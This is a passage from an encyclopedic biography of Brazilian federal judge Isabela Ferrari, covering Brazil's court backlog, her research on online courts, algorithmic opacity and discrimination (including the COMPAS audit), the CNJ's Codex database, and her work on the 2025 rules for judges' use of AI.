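# Isabela Ferrari: Brazilian federal judge and scholar of law and technology

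## Legal education and the federal bench

Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge and a scholar of law and technology. Ferrari took office in 2012, began to study artificial intelligence (AI) in courts in 2016, and later joined the working group that drafted Brazil's binding rules for judges who use generative AI. Ferrari's research covers software that courts are starting to use in deciding cases. In *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*, an essay on an Oxford University site that spells the first name "Isabella", Ferrari (2025) writes both as a judge who uses AI tools every day and as an academic who has studied their risks.

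The combination also calls for some care with the evidence, because Ferrari has a stake in the policy and is a main source for the account below of how Brazilian judges work and why they want AI.

### Degrees and appointment

Ferrari holds a master's degree with honours and a doctorate, both in public law, from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), according to RegHorizon's *Isabela Ferrari*, an undated speaker's note. In an older note, RegHorizon described Ferrari as a federal judge and doctoral candidate, so the doctorate, on algorithmic discrimination in the judiciary, overlapped with work on the bench. So did a stay as a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School in 2016–17, which is listed in Carnegie Council's *Isabela Ferrari*. These notes do not give Ferrari's first law degree, the date of the master's, the entrance examination or the court units in which Ferrari has served.

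Brazil recruits its career judges through a public competition, the *concurso público*, which Article 93 of the 1988 Constitution requires. Candidates sit tests and earn credit for qualifications, and the bar association takes part at every stage. Candidates need a law degree and at least three years of legal practice, and those who succeed start as substitute judges. Unlike federal judges in the United States, they are not nominated by a president or confirmed by a senate.

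The career of another judge, Luísa Militão, gives some idea of the route to the federal bench. Militão, the youngest person to take office as a federal judge in Brazil, told her story in Correio Braziliense's *Nesse momento tive a certeza que ser juíza era o meu propósito* (2025). She finished a law degree at 21, then prepared for public examinations and passed those for a prosecutor's post in the state of Bahia and for a public defender's office. Such examinations fill posts across the public legal service, and a candidate may sit several before becoming a judge.

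### The Second Region, the CNJ and the vara

Brazil's judiciary has five branches: federal, state, labour, electoral and military. The federal branch broadly handles disputes involving the federal government and its agencies, and six regional courts hear its appeals. One of them, the Federal Regional Court of the Second Region (TRF2), covers the states of Rio de Janeiro and Espírito Santo, according to *Honourable Ms Justice Claudia Valéria Bastos Fernandes Marques*, CMS Education's profile of another judge there. The Oxford essay lists TRF2 as Ferrari's affiliation, but this does not mean she is one of its appeal judges, who have a different title, *desembargador federal*.

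The National Council of Justice (CNJ) is the administrative body above the branches of the judiciary. It decides no cases, but it coordinates national policy for the courts, monitors their performance and regulates their use of technology. Its authority covers every court except the Supreme Court, whose president also heads the council. Ferrari points out that the CNJ's resolutions are administrative acts, not statutes, so the council can amend them without waiting for a parliamentary procedure. This matters a good deal to a judge interested in AI, because it meant the judiciary could write its own national rules on the subject, with judges taking part, before Congress had passed any.

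*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which Ferrari wrote with a student and a professor at Berkeley's law school, gives the fullest description of a judge's daily work. The article compares Brazil, China and the United States, and its Brazilian part draws on Ferrari's experience. In Brazil, each first-instance judge presides over a *vara*, a unit that is both courtroom and administrative office. The judge rules on cases and manages the staff, docket, hearings and procedural routines.

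Ferrari and colleagues call the managerial half of a judge's job "invisible labor" and argue that legal education and scholarship neglect it. Judges have to choose which cases to take first, as far as procedure allows, supervise employees with different jobs, deal with the expectations of lawyers and litigants, and get by with outdated computer systems. Much of the legal work is also repetitive. The article relies on an IBM case study in which judges spend hours on electronic pleadings that run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few details, and then write almost identical judgments. IBM has a commercial interest in that picture, but Ferrari, a judge for more than a decade, evidently found it credible.

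Judges have used the administrative autonomy that comes with running a vara to pilot digital tools and change how their offices handle cases, without a national programme requiring it. This autonomy also makes coordination harder. The CNJ can set policy for the whole country, but many separate offices with different ways of working have to carry it out.

### The caseload

In an interview with Guthrie, in *Brazil's Overwhelmed Judiciary, Desperate for Help, Turns to Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrari called the backlog "a desperate situation". Her two recent publications give different figures for it. The Berkeley article gives 83.8 million active cases, a settlement rate of around 12% and about 8.6 final rulings per judge per working day. The Oxford essay gives 80 million cases, a settlement rate below 8% and an average of nine decisions a day.

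The backlog figures differ mostly because they come from different years. The figure of 83.8 million is for 2023. At the end of 2024 the courts had 80.6 million cases pending, according to *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), the CNJ's annual statistical report. That was 3.5 million fewer than a year earlier, the largest fall in the series. Ferrari's 80 million appears to be the 2024 figure, rounded.

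The daily figures differ even less, since 8.6 rounds to nine, but both publications describe the number loosely. In the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2024* (2024), 8.6 is the number of cases *resolved* per judge per working day in 2023, when the average judge closed more than 2,000 cases. Closing a case differs from ruling on it, because a case can stay open after the ruling while the winner tries to collect. Judges also issue many interim rulings on motions and evidence, which the figure doesn't include. The average rose to 2,389 closed cases per judge in 2024, which would be roughly ten per working day.

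The settlement rates are harder to reconcile. A fall from 12% to under 8% within a year or so seems unlikely, and Ferrari cites no source for the lower figure, whereas the Berkeley article cites one for the 12%. The two rates may cover different courts or different stages of a case. The judiciary does treat its branches separately when setting settlement targets. The national targets for 2026, as summarised in *Metas 2026* by the regional labour court TRT3, require state courts to raise their settlement rate by one percentage point over 2025, with a threshold of 18%. Until someone traces the lower figure, 12% is the safer one to use, though most disputes need a judge's decision on either figure.

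Newer counts show the backlog falling by about 11% over two years, from 84.4 million pending cases for 2023 to 79.1 million for 2024 and 75,011,830 at the start of 2026, according to CNJ data reported in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário e cita 75 milhões* (2026). The 2023 and 2024 totals do not match the figure in the earlier reports, so the council has probably revised its series. The revised totals fit the flow of cases fairly well, since in 2024 the courts closed 5.4 million more cases than they opened and the revised backlog fell by 5.3 million.

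Courts are deciding more cases, and Nogueira (2026) reported in *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* that they again decided more than they received in 2025. The totals alone do not show what part AI played, if any. Edson Fachin, president of both the Supreme Court and the CNJ, still described the 75 million cases as the result of an inefficient response by the state. He was speaking in June 2026 at the launch of Projeto Atalaia, a CNJ platform that uses AI to detect abusive and artificial lawsuits across the country.

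Demand keeps growing. Campos (2026), in the newspaper column *Data Venia*, cited a legal yearbook that counted about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, up 61% from 25.3 million in 2009. The number of judges grew by only 18%, to 16,108, so new cases per judge rose from about 1,850 to about 2,530 a year. The CNJ counted more judges, 18,748 at the end of 2024, presumably because it defines the group differently. The load per judge is lighter using the CNJ's count, but still heavy.

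The CNJ also compares Brazil with Europe, using Brazilian figures for 2024:

| Indicator | Brazil | Europe |
|---|---:|---:|
| New cases per 100 inhabitants | 18.55 | 4.44 |
| Pending cases per 100 inhabitants | 37.93 | 2.58 |
| Judges per 100,000 inhabitants | 9 | 18 |
| New cases per judge | 2,103 | 249 |
| Cases closed per judge | 2,389 | 252 |
| Pending cases per judge | 4,300 | 145 |

These comparisons are rough because legal systems differ in what they count as a case, but definitions can't easily explain gaps this wide. A Brazilian judge closes more than nine times as many cases as a European one and still has almost thirty times as many waiting, so it is hard to blame the backlog on idle judges. Brazilians bring about four times as many cases per head, Brazil has half as many judges per head, and unfinished cases from earlier years have piled up.

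The federal courts, Ferrari's branch of the judiciary, had 11.9 million cases pending at the end of 2024. They received 5.3 million cases that year and closed 6.8 million, 37.6% more than the year before. Federal cases last four years on average. Deciding who is right takes an average of two years and three months, while enforcement, in which the court makes the loser pay or comply, takes six years and two months. Courts therefore spend a good deal of their time finding debtors and their assets. As Campos notes, the state is among the largest litigants in the country, above all in tax enforcement and in claims for pensions and welfare benefits. Much of this work would be familiar to someone trained in public law.

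Ferrari and her colleagues attribute Brazil's high volume of lawsuits first to the Constitution, which guarantees access to the courts and free legal assistance for those who cannot afford it. Nearly 30% of cases had such assistance in 2021. They also cite the size of the legal profession, which had 1.4 million licensed lawyers in 2024, or one for every 152 people, which they say is the highest ratio in the world. Brazil had fewer than 7,000 public defenders in 2022, however, and courts have to rely on private lawyers to fill the gap. Ferrari and her colleagues conclude that AI is becoming "increasingly essential" if the courts are to cope. The figures show that judges need help, but they do not by themselves show that AI is the best form of it, since more judges, more settlements or fewer lawsuits by the state would also reduce the load.

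### Predictive and generative AI

Brazilian courts already had digital files when AI tools arrived, which was a practical advantage. Electronic case processing began in 2006, and by 2021 litigants filed 97.2% of new cases electronically. Ferrari and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI that can work on such files. Predictive AI finds patterns in past data to classify cases or forecast outcomes. A court can use it, for example, to flag a new lawsuit that duplicates a pending case. It works poorly in situations unlike any in the data. Generative AI produces new text or other content, and a judge can use it to summarise a long case file. Its answers to the same request may vary, and some contain "hallucinations", plausible statements that are factually false or legally unsound, so the judge still has to check the summary against the file.

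## The Harvard research stay and the book on digital justice

In a 2022 podcast from Carnegie Council, a US institute for ethics in international affairs, Ferrari recalled going to Harvard Law School in 2016 to study comparative law and first encountering AI there. AI seemed likely to change the whole legal world within a few years, and Ferrari, who had been a judge for four years, began to ask how it would affect courts. Ferrari first looked at online courts, which handle some or all of a case over the internet, and at the benefits AI could bring. Ferrari later turned to AI's problems, starting with opacity, the difficulty of seeing how an algorithm reached its output, and then bias, which Ferrari was still studying when the podcast came out.

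The publications fit this account only roughly. The earliest piece that Ferrari cites from the period in *Accountability de Algoritmos* (2019) is an article on legal practice in "exponential times", which she wrote with Daniel Becker for the legal news site JOTA in October 2017. An article on settling disputes online followed in February 2018 and already raised a concern about algorithms. A longer article on the risks of algorithms came out that September, well before the book with Ferrari's chapters on online courts. Her interests in the benefits and the risks probably grew together, with the emphasis shifting towards risks over time.

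### Online dispute resolution

*Sistemas de resolução de conflitos online* (Ferrari and Maia, 2018) is about online dispute resolution (ODR), which uses software, the internet and sometimes AI to settle or prevent disputes. Ferrari and Andrea Maia wrote it for a magazine read by Brazilian lawyers and judges. Maia was vice-president for mediation at CBMA, a Brazilian mediation and arbitration centre.

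Brazilian litigants filed 70.1% of new cases electronically in 2016, but Ferrari and Maia saw electronic files as only a beginning. They described three phases in courts' use of technology, following the online dispute resolution scholars Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy. Courts first use technology to administer cases more efficiently, then to give the public more information and better tools. In the last phase, AI carries out some or all of the procedure.

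Ferrari and Maia's main example was eBay, which in 1999 began to offer mediation by email to buyers and sellers in dispute. In the first two weeks 225 people used it, and more than half of the disputes were resolved. By the time of the article, eBay had software through which the two sides negotiated, and it handled 60 million disputes a year, 80% of which were settled. Early ODR copied offline mediation. Ferrari and Maia argued that its real potential lay in the differences, because the parties need not be available at the same time and stored data can reveal patterns of behaviour that help to prevent later conflicts.

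Brazil had a simpler system, consumidor.gov.br, a Ministry of Justice site where consumers and companies discussed complaints directly. It had no AI to guide a negotiation. At the end, users recorded whether the company had resolved the complaint, and the site published rankings based on the results.

Ferrari and Maia acknowledged that most of their examples came from outside the courts, which limits what the examples can show. A buyer on eBay usually wants a refund on a small purchase from a seller who wants to keep trading there. Claiming a pension from the state is different, so eBay's settlement rate is weak evidence about such cases. Ferrari and Maia also mentioned court systems in Australia and the United Kingdom, but gave no results for them.

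In the article, Ferrari and Maia also asked what happens to judicial neutrality, legitimacy and the right to be heard if the facilitator is software built on data from earlier cases. They asked, too, how developers had built the algorithms that judges in Wisconsin used to assess the risk posed by prisoners. They left these questions open and concluded that ODR in courts was inevitable, so the only real issue was how to introduce it. This conclusion seems hasty, because a court could protect the right to be heard by keeping some procedures offline.

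In October 2022, Ferrari helped examine a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Espírito Santo, Guilherme's *Online Dispute Resolution e devido processo legal* (2022), about online dispute resolution and due process.

### Justiça Digital

Ferrari coordinated the book *Justiça Digital* ("Digital Justice") and wrote chapters on online courts for it. One biographical note dates the book to 2019, but the catalogue record in the first edition (Ferrari, Leite and colleagues, 2020) gives 2020. The book grew out of courses at Instituto New Law, a teaching institute where Ferrari was academic coordinator. Its opening pages describe a style of teaching that uses case studies, podcasts, discussion forums and masterclasses, intended to make lawyers leaders of change rather than its victims.

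Ferrari wrote the first eight of the sixteen chapters. They kept their titles in the revised edition of 2021, Ferrari's *Justiça Digital*, where they take up 94 pages:

| Chapter | Subject | Pages |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Digital justice and why the present moment is unique | 8 |
| 2 | Conflict and innovation: an introduction to ODR | 12 |
| 3 | Online courts: introduction | 10 |
| 4 | Online courts: general overview | 16 |
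| 5 | From online courts to data-driven justice | 10 |
| 6 | How "non-programmed" algorithms work | 12 |
| 7 | Risks of algorithms used in decisions | 14 |
| 8 | Regulation of algorithms | 12 |

The book follows the order in which Ferrari said in the podcast that she studied the two subjects, and it gives them almost equal space, with 36 pages on online courts and 38 on algorithms. No chapter title mentions bias, which became the subject of her doctorate.

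The other contributors to the first edition wrote about practice. Rafael Leite surveyed technology in Brazilian courts in two chapters. Giovani Ravagnani wrote five chapters, including three on legal analytics, which uses data about lawsuits to prevent disputes and map legal risks. Bruno Feigelson wrote the last chapter, on the future of the legal profession. In the second edition, Ferrari and Bernardo de Araujo covered that topic instead.

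The 2021 edition also has three new chapters on developments in Brazil. One covers the "100% digital court", in which every step of a case takes place online. Another covers Mandamus, which applies AI to carrying out court orders. The third covers VICTOR, a predictive system that the Supreme Court introduced in 2019 to help decide which appeals it should hear. An appeal to that court must raise an issue of general importance, and developers trained VICTOR to recognise 28 such issues. Ferrari and colleagues explain that the system could return "inconclusive", and that a civil servant made the final decision in every case.

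### Learning algorithms and the "fallacy of transparency"

In September 2018, before the book appeared, Ferrari, Becker and Erik Navarro Wolkart published "Arbitrium ex machina" in the law journal *Revista dos Tribunais*, on the risks of decisions informed by algorithms and the need to regulate them. Ferrari restated two of its points in the 2019 article. The first is that opacity is a greater concern than flawed training data or even discriminatory effects, though both are serious. The second is that an algorithm is comprehensible only when a person can explain the logic of a specific decision, for instance by saying how particular inputs influenced it.

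Most of the 2019 article concerns why learning systems tend to fail this test. An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that tells a computer what to do. In a programmed algorithm, a person has written each step and can follow the route from input to output. In machine learning, the developer supplies data and a goal, and the computer works out the steps. Ferrari distinguishes three forms:

- In *supervised* learning, people label the data beforehand. A bank can supply past credit histories marked as good or bad risks, and the system adjusts its internal values until its outputs match the labels.
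- In *unsupervised* learning, the data has no labels, and the system looks for structure in it.
- In *reinforcement* learning, the system receives feedback on its results, such as the score in a game, and adjusts to improve them.

In the bank's case, nobody writes down the final rule for granting a loan. The system derives it from the data, and it may combine hundreds or thousands of smaller rules and probabilities. Ferrari argues that even the programmer can rarely explain how the system reached an output. People also tend to treat such results as scientific, so they question them less than they should.

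The usual remedy is to demand the source code, and developers reply that it is a trade secret. Ferrari calls this debate the "fallacy of transparency". Transparency requires both access and comprehension, a distinction she takes from Mittelstadt and colleagues, and legal scholars had concentrated on access. But the source code of a learning system shows how it learned, not the rule it arrived at. A court that rejected the trade-secret claim and read all the code could still be unable to explain the decision.

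Ferrari's leading example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison. The judge had relied on COMPAS, a private program that rated Loomis a high risk for violence, reoffending and flight. Loomis asked to see the criteria behind the rating, but the program's developer claimed trade secrecy. The state supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that his offence and criminal record would have led to the same sentence anyway.

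Ferrari's argument implies that the code alone would have been of little use to Loomis. That is right if COMPAS applied a rule too complex for anyone to understand, but if it applied fixed weights to a set of answers, Loomis could have learned a good deal from seeing the weights. Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, it was hard to know which kind of rule it used. Access therefore matters more, at least as a first step, than the phrase "fallacy of transparency" suggests.

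Ferrari's own proposals start earlier, at the design stage, because a system not designed to be controllable is difficult to control afterwards. Machine-learning techniques also differ in how opaque they are, and some developers can structure what Ferrari calls semantic AI so that it justifies its choices. Ferrari therefore asks whether a government may legitimately use a black box for sensitive decisions when a more explainable system is feasible. This is probably the article's most practical question for courts, since they can ask it before they buy or build a system.

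The article then presents four technical tools from work by Joshua Kroll and colleagues:

- *Software verification* examines a program as it runs and establishes that certain properties always hold.
- *Cryptographic commitments* work like a sealed envelope. A tax authority could lock in its criteria for flagging returns, keep them secret so that taxpayers cannot game them, and later prove that it had not changed them. Knowing that disclosure will come should also discourage officials from choosing improper criteria.
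- *Zero-knowledge proofs* let an agency prove that its decision rule has some property without revealing the rule.
- *Fair random choices* protect a lottery from tampering by insiders. Kroll and colleagues had the US visa lottery in mind.

These tools provide what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They can show, for example, that an agency applied the same rule to different people. Ferrari accepted that they do not guarantee a fair result. They also fall short of the test in "Arbitrium ex machina", because someone in Loomis's position could receive proof that the program had treated everybody alike and still not learn why their score was high. Ferrari wrote that the answer to the problem of explainability lay outside the law and that nobody had yet found it.

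Three years later, Ferrari sounded no more confident. Asked on the Carnegie Council podcast whether an accountable AI was imaginable, Ferrari compared it to imagining heaven and said that people could only take the next step, as if walking in the dark with a flashlight. The other guest, the technology and law researcher Kobi Leins, argued that AI will never be accountable, because accountability belongs to the people who build, connect and use the systems. The two views are partly compatible, since a judge who has to answer for a decision needs to understand the tool behind it.

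### Codex and data-driven justice

The title of Ferrari's *Cortes online III*, the last of the three chapters on online courts, moves from online courts to "data-driven justice". In the podcast, Ferrari gave Codex, a CNJ system, as her example of what data could do for courts.

To understand the country's enormous caseload, the CNJ first asked each court for data, which civil servants compiled and sent in. Because almost all lawsuits were already electronic, the council then decided to develop Codex, a system that would collect the information automatically. In the first stage, Codex gathered basic facts about each lawsuit, such as the parties, the judge, the topic and whether the case had reached an appeal. These facts are enough to see where cases pile up and plan accordingly.

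In the second stage, Codex would read the documents in the case files. The CNJ could then see what the parties had argued, which laws judges applied, what they decided, how long cases took and how consistent the decisions were. Ferrari called this the first step towards real data science in the judiciary. Full coverage would also need data from the Supreme Court, which the CNJ does not oversee.

By the time of the Berkeley article, Codex held more than 337 million proceedings, with both basic data and full-text documents. That is over four times as many cases as were pending in Brazil, so most of them must be finished. Ferrari and colleagues describe Codex as a "data lake", a central store for both organised records and raw text. The CNJ built it with the state court of Rondônia, and it supports statistical analysis, the design of regulation and the training of AI models.

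Codex also addresses an old problem with Brazilian courts' electronic systems. The courts had developed many separate ones, often from the bottom up, and some could not exchange data even between the first and second instances of the same court system. Ferrari and colleagues write that Codex now makes integration "seamless", but its size does not establish that. A large collection can still contain gaps and inconsistent labels, and the article offers no measure of data quality.

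Ferrari expected the second stage to change how judges work. At present, judges decide lawsuits one at a time. Under what Ferrari calls an algorithmic logic, people would break a large problem into small ones, find a solution for each and train an algorithm to apply those solutions. With the contents of all case files available, courts could draft decisions automatically or even build a robot judge. The question would then be what we shouldn't do with AI, rather than what we can do with it.

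This position is more cautious than that of the 2018 article, where the only question was how to introduce the technology. It may overstate what data makes possible, because past decisions are a weak guide to new kinds of dispute, and relying on them can repeat old mistakes. But the argument does not depend on a robot judge deciding cases well. Once a court has enough data to build one, someone has to decide whether to allow it. Ferrari did not list forbidden uses in the podcast, but the CNJ's 2025 rules did.

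Leins had spent months as a junior lawyer reading thousands of papers in basements and was happy for software to take over document review, but had doubts about going further. Leins said that law is already limited to a narrow group, and that if people also need data science to question a court's systems, fewer will be able to ask why a decision went against them. Leins added that France had banned analytics on judicial decisions to keep the human element, but conceded that such a ban could leave biases hidden. Brazil has done the opposite with Codex, and Ferrari listed the ability to check judges' consistency as one of its benefits.

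## The doctorate on algorithmic discrimination and the teaching of judges

Ferrari's doctoral thesis at UERJ dealt with algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the way people build, train or use an algorithm leads to unjustified worse treatment of a group. RegHorizon gives the thesis title in English as *Algorithmic Discrimination within the Judiciary*. Emais published Ferrari's *Discriminação algorítmica e Poder Judiciário* in 2023, and since the titles match, the book is presumably the thesis or a revision of it. The speaker's notes don't include a supervisor or a defence date. The text is hard to find outside the printed book, so Ferrari's articles and the 2022 podcast are the best guide to its argument.

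The Berkeley article refers readers to pages 75–95 of the book for real cases of AI in courts. In the same passage, Ferrari and colleagues sort uses of predictive AI by risk. They rate software as low-risk if it spots duplicate or time-barred lawsuits or searches financial databases for a debtor's assets. Tools that group lawsuits by type or recommend relevant laws and precedents carry moderate risk. The high-risk tools find similar cases so that a judge can use the earlier rulings as models.

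This scale mostly measures how close a tool comes to the judge's own decision, which is a sensible start but can understate the harm of clerical errors. If an asset search confuses two people with the same name, a court may freeze the wrong bank account.

### How discrimination enters a system

The 2019 article on accountability opened with three cases, and Ferrari traced each to a different fault. In one, Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, was building a robot to play peekaboo and found that its face-recognition software could not detect her face. She finished the project with a white mask and her roommate's help. Later, at a start-up in Hong Kong, another program also failed to detect her face because its developers had used the same underlying software. Ferrari blamed incomplete training data.

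Ferrari's second case was software that assessed teachers at some public schools in New York and recommended dismissing those who scored badly. Parents and pupils had rated some of these teachers highly, and in this case Ferrari blamed the criteria. The third case was that of Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin prisoner whom the COMPAS program had rated as high-risk. Ferrari wrote that ethnicity had contributed significantly to the rating.

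That last diagnosis is probably wrong, at least if it means that the program took race as an input. ProPublica, the news organisation whose investigation Ferrari cites, reported that race was not among the COMPAS questions. But leaving race out does not guarantee equal treatment, because other answers, such as those about past arrests or the arrests of friends and relatives, are related to race and can still produce racial differences.

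Discrimination can also come from the people using a system. Ferrari and colleagues write that users of generative AI can introduce it with slanted prompts, selective searches or repeated questions that reinforce a prejudice. They also cite Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who evaluated risk scores in sentencing and found that judges often departed from the recommendations, and followed recommendations of leniency more often for white defendants than for Black ones. In another study they cite, of 27,357 drug sentences in Virginia, a risk tool reduced a disparity between the sexes but produced a racial disparity in favour of white offenders.

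### The case for testing before use

On the Carnegie Council podcast, the host asked how courts could check AI for racial, gender and class bias. Ferrari said that it would be best to see the bias at first look, in the decision the AI suggests, but that nobody could yet do this. It is difficult because discrimination involves a comparison, and one defendant's high score looks the same whether or not the system treats that defendant's group unfairly.

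Ferrari said the answer for now is auditing, which means examining a large number of results for a biased pattern. But she objected that an audit needs many earlier decisions, so by the time it reveals a problem, the system has already affected the people in the data. In her view, courts should therefore test and monitor a system rigorously before letting it decide anything, and do so for longer when the decision touches a core value such as freedom.

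The conclusion is sound, but the premise needs a small change. An audit requires many cases with known outcomes, but the system need not have influenced those cases. A court can run new software on old files and compare its predictions with what happened. In criminal cases this test is incomplete, because defendants whom judges kept in custody had little chance to commit new offences. The files show only how released defendants behaved, and they may differ from those who were detained.

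Ferrari did not say how long a test should last, but its length matters less than the number of cases it covers. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants in one group and 30% in another. By the usual statistical conventions, an auditor would need about 290 harmless defendants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the rates were 20% and 25%, the auditor would need almost 1,100 from each.

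A single vara would be unlikely to have that many comparable cases. The CNJ's Codex database might, if the files record the characteristic in question.

### What the COMPAS audit found

On the podcast, Ferrari described COMPAS as an algorithm used in Wisconsin to estimate whether a defendant would flee. She said that after years of use, people found it was biased against African Americans. Her account conflates two places and several scores. Loomis's case came from Wisconsin and concerned his sentence, while the well-known finding of bias came from Broward County, Florida. Defendants awaiting trial there received separate COMPAS scores for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Ferrari's own 2019 article had made clear that the program assessed more than the risk of flight.

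ProPublica published the finding in 2016 in *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and colleagues. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among the people with no new charges, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. But among those who did face new charges, 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the Black ones had low scores.

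Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. It replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, a property that statisticians call predictive parity. Both sides could be right about the numbers, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
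| People flagged as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which is the kind of defence the company made. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged, which is the kind of complaint ProPublica made. Researchers later proved that whenever two groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, no score can have both predictive parity and equal rates of both kinds of error. The recorded reoffending rates are also open to doubt, since new charges depend partly on whom the police arrest.

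Ferrari's argument still holds after the correction. The Florida audit needed thousands of scored defendants and two years of follow-up, during which courts kept using the scores. Wisconsin is also a better example than the one she gave. When its supreme court ruled against Loomis in 2016, it required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry several warnings, including that nobody had completed a study checking the program on Wisconsin's own population. A court had therefore been sentencing people with the help of a tool that lacked the local test Ferrari asks for.

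The dispute adds a step to her proposal. Before testing starts, a court has to decide which measure of fairness the system must meet, and preferably publish its choice. Otherwise the developer can report whichever measure the system passes. There is a good case for giving priority to false alarms in decisions about liberty, since they can keep harmless people in prison. But a court that did so would have to accept that the same score meant different things for different groups.

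COMPAS also counts against Ferrari's 2019 claim that opacity is a greater worry than discriminatory effects. ProPublica found the disparity using only scores and public records, without seeing the program's formula. An explanation of one defendant's score might never have revealed it. Opacity is still a serious problem for someone like Loomis, who wants to contest his own score, but a judge who could explain every score might still be using a discriminatory system.

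The behaviour that Stevenson and Doleac found arose from what judges did with the recommendations, so testing the software alone would miss it. A trial would have to include judges, for instance by comparing their rulings on the same files with and without the tool. Monitoring would also need to continue after the trial, since judges may come to trust the tool more or learn to ignore it.

### Ferrari and Leins on accountability

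Longer testing would reduce the harm from a faulty system even if nobody could fully explain the system. This fits Ferrari's view of accountable AI as a distant goal to approach one step at a time.

Leins thinks only people can be accountable. To make that possible, Leins said, anyone harmed by a system should be able to raise the alarm, and governments should regulate the field. Leins cited banking as evidence that regulation need not prevent adoption, since banking is heavily regulated and has been among the quickest industries to take up AI. But banks have more money and stronger commercial reasons to adopt AI than courts do, so the comparison shows only that an industry can be regulated and still adopt AI quickly.

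Ferrari and Leins differ in practice when a system passes its tests and still harms someone. In her proposal, Ferrari does not say who is responsible in that case. Leins holds that some person always is, and in a court this would naturally include the judge who signed the decision. But a judge can hardly answer for a defect that only a study of thousands of cases would reveal, so the people who approved the tool should share the responsibility. Ferrari's testing phase would help by leaving a record of what those people knew.

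Leins also doubted that software could do the checking. Companies were already selling AI tools to review other AI tools, and the reviewing tools had biases of their own, including in how much racism or sexism they tolerated. At a conference, Leins had heard a panellist say that biased systems were acceptable if they were no worse than humans. Leins objected that machines, unlike humans, are not subject to the law.

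This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but the comparison with humans still matters. If judges discriminate more than a tested system would, refusing the system also harms people. Ferrari and colleagues cite a survey in which Black participants rated courts where judges used AI higher for legitimacy and fair procedure than white and Hispanic participants did. They suggest that groups with a history of unequal treatment may see AI as a possible check on judges' bias. However, the survey measured perceptions, and people can trust a system that treats them badly.

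Some people also think that no test could justify certain uses of algorithms. Leins described a paper, presented at a conference on language processing, that proposed automating sentencing, including the death penalty, with no human involved. When the conference's reviewers asked the researchers to consider the ethics, they added a short paragraph and presented the paper otherwise unchanged. *Avaliação algorítmica discriminatória em processo penal*, a Portuguese-language article on COMPAS, raises the related objection that the program is eroding the right to a human decision in criminal cases, which would apply even if the scores were free of racial bias.

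### Teaching and advisory posts

When asked how to make AI easier for the public to understand, Ferrari said that information was often already available. Developers and users of AI have a duty to provide it, but many people do not know to look for it or cannot understand what they find. She recommended education, beginning in schools. Much of her own teaching has been for lawyers and judges, who are better placed than most people to question a court's software.

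| Post or appointment | Date |
|---|---|
| Academic coordinator, New Law Institute | In post in 2019 |
| Board member, The Future Society/Brasil | In post in 2019 |
| Member of the administrative and environmental law committee, TRF2's school for judges | In post in 2019 |
| Teacher of administrative law, Curso Ênfase | In post in 2019 |
| Member, UNESCO working group on information accessibility | From 2019 |
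| Distinguished Jurist Lecturer, Judiciary of Trinidad and Tobago | 2021 |
| Teacher, UNESCO online course on AI and the rule of law | By 2022 |

The 2019 entries come from the author's note to Ferrari's article, which gives no start or end dates for the posts. Her link with the New Law Institute continued into the following year, when the catalogue record for *Justiça Digital* in Ferrari (2020) listed the institute beside her name. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance. An undated RegHorizon note lists Ferrari as an adviser there, whereas the 2019 article lists her as a board member of its Brazilian arm. She may have held both roles, or both descriptions may refer to the same one.

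Ferrari's posts at the judges' school and Curso Ênfase were in administrative law, which covers the powers and duties of public bodies. The subject was close to her field at UERJ and is relevant to her question about governments' use of opaque systems.

The UNESCO working group belongs to the agency's Information for All Programme. Its chairman, Cordel Green, introduced the podcast on which Ferrari and Leins spoke, part of a series that accompanied a September 2022 conference on AI and access to information. Ferrari had by then belonged to this network for three years. The setting was friendly, and the host did not challenge the COMPAS example.

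UNESCO's course is a massive open online course for judges and others who work in courts. The Trinidad and Tobago appointment came from that country's judiciary, so by 2021 Ferrari had an audience among judges abroad. The speaker's notes do not describe the content of the lecture or of her part of the course.

Brazilian judges can now also take courses on using generative AI in legal writing. Ferrari and colleagues single out the courses of another judge, George Marmelstein, for their practical focus. The CNJ's 2025 rules require judges to be trained before they use these tools.

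## Drafting and defending Brazil's rules on AI in courts

The training requirement for judges comes from Resolution 615, the CNJ's 2025 rules on AI in courts. Ferrari was a member of the group that drafted them and has since defended them in print.

### The working group

In 2023 a petitioner brought a case to the CNJ over ChatGPT in the courts. The CNJ (2023) refused to issue an urgent order that April, but the case continued. On 30 November Luís Roberto Barroso, then the council's president, created a working group on AI, citing a decision in the case as one of his reasons. The CNJ eventually rejected the petition, noting that the group was already studying the matter.

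The rules then in force, Resolution 332 of 2020, covered tools designed for courts and built by them, alone or with partners. Itabira Online reported that the rules did not mention rulings drafted by AI. But judges had begun to use ChatGPT and Claude on their own initiative to summarise documents, transcribe hearings and prepare preliminary analyses, according to Ferrari and colleagues, and some courts were already building generative tools.

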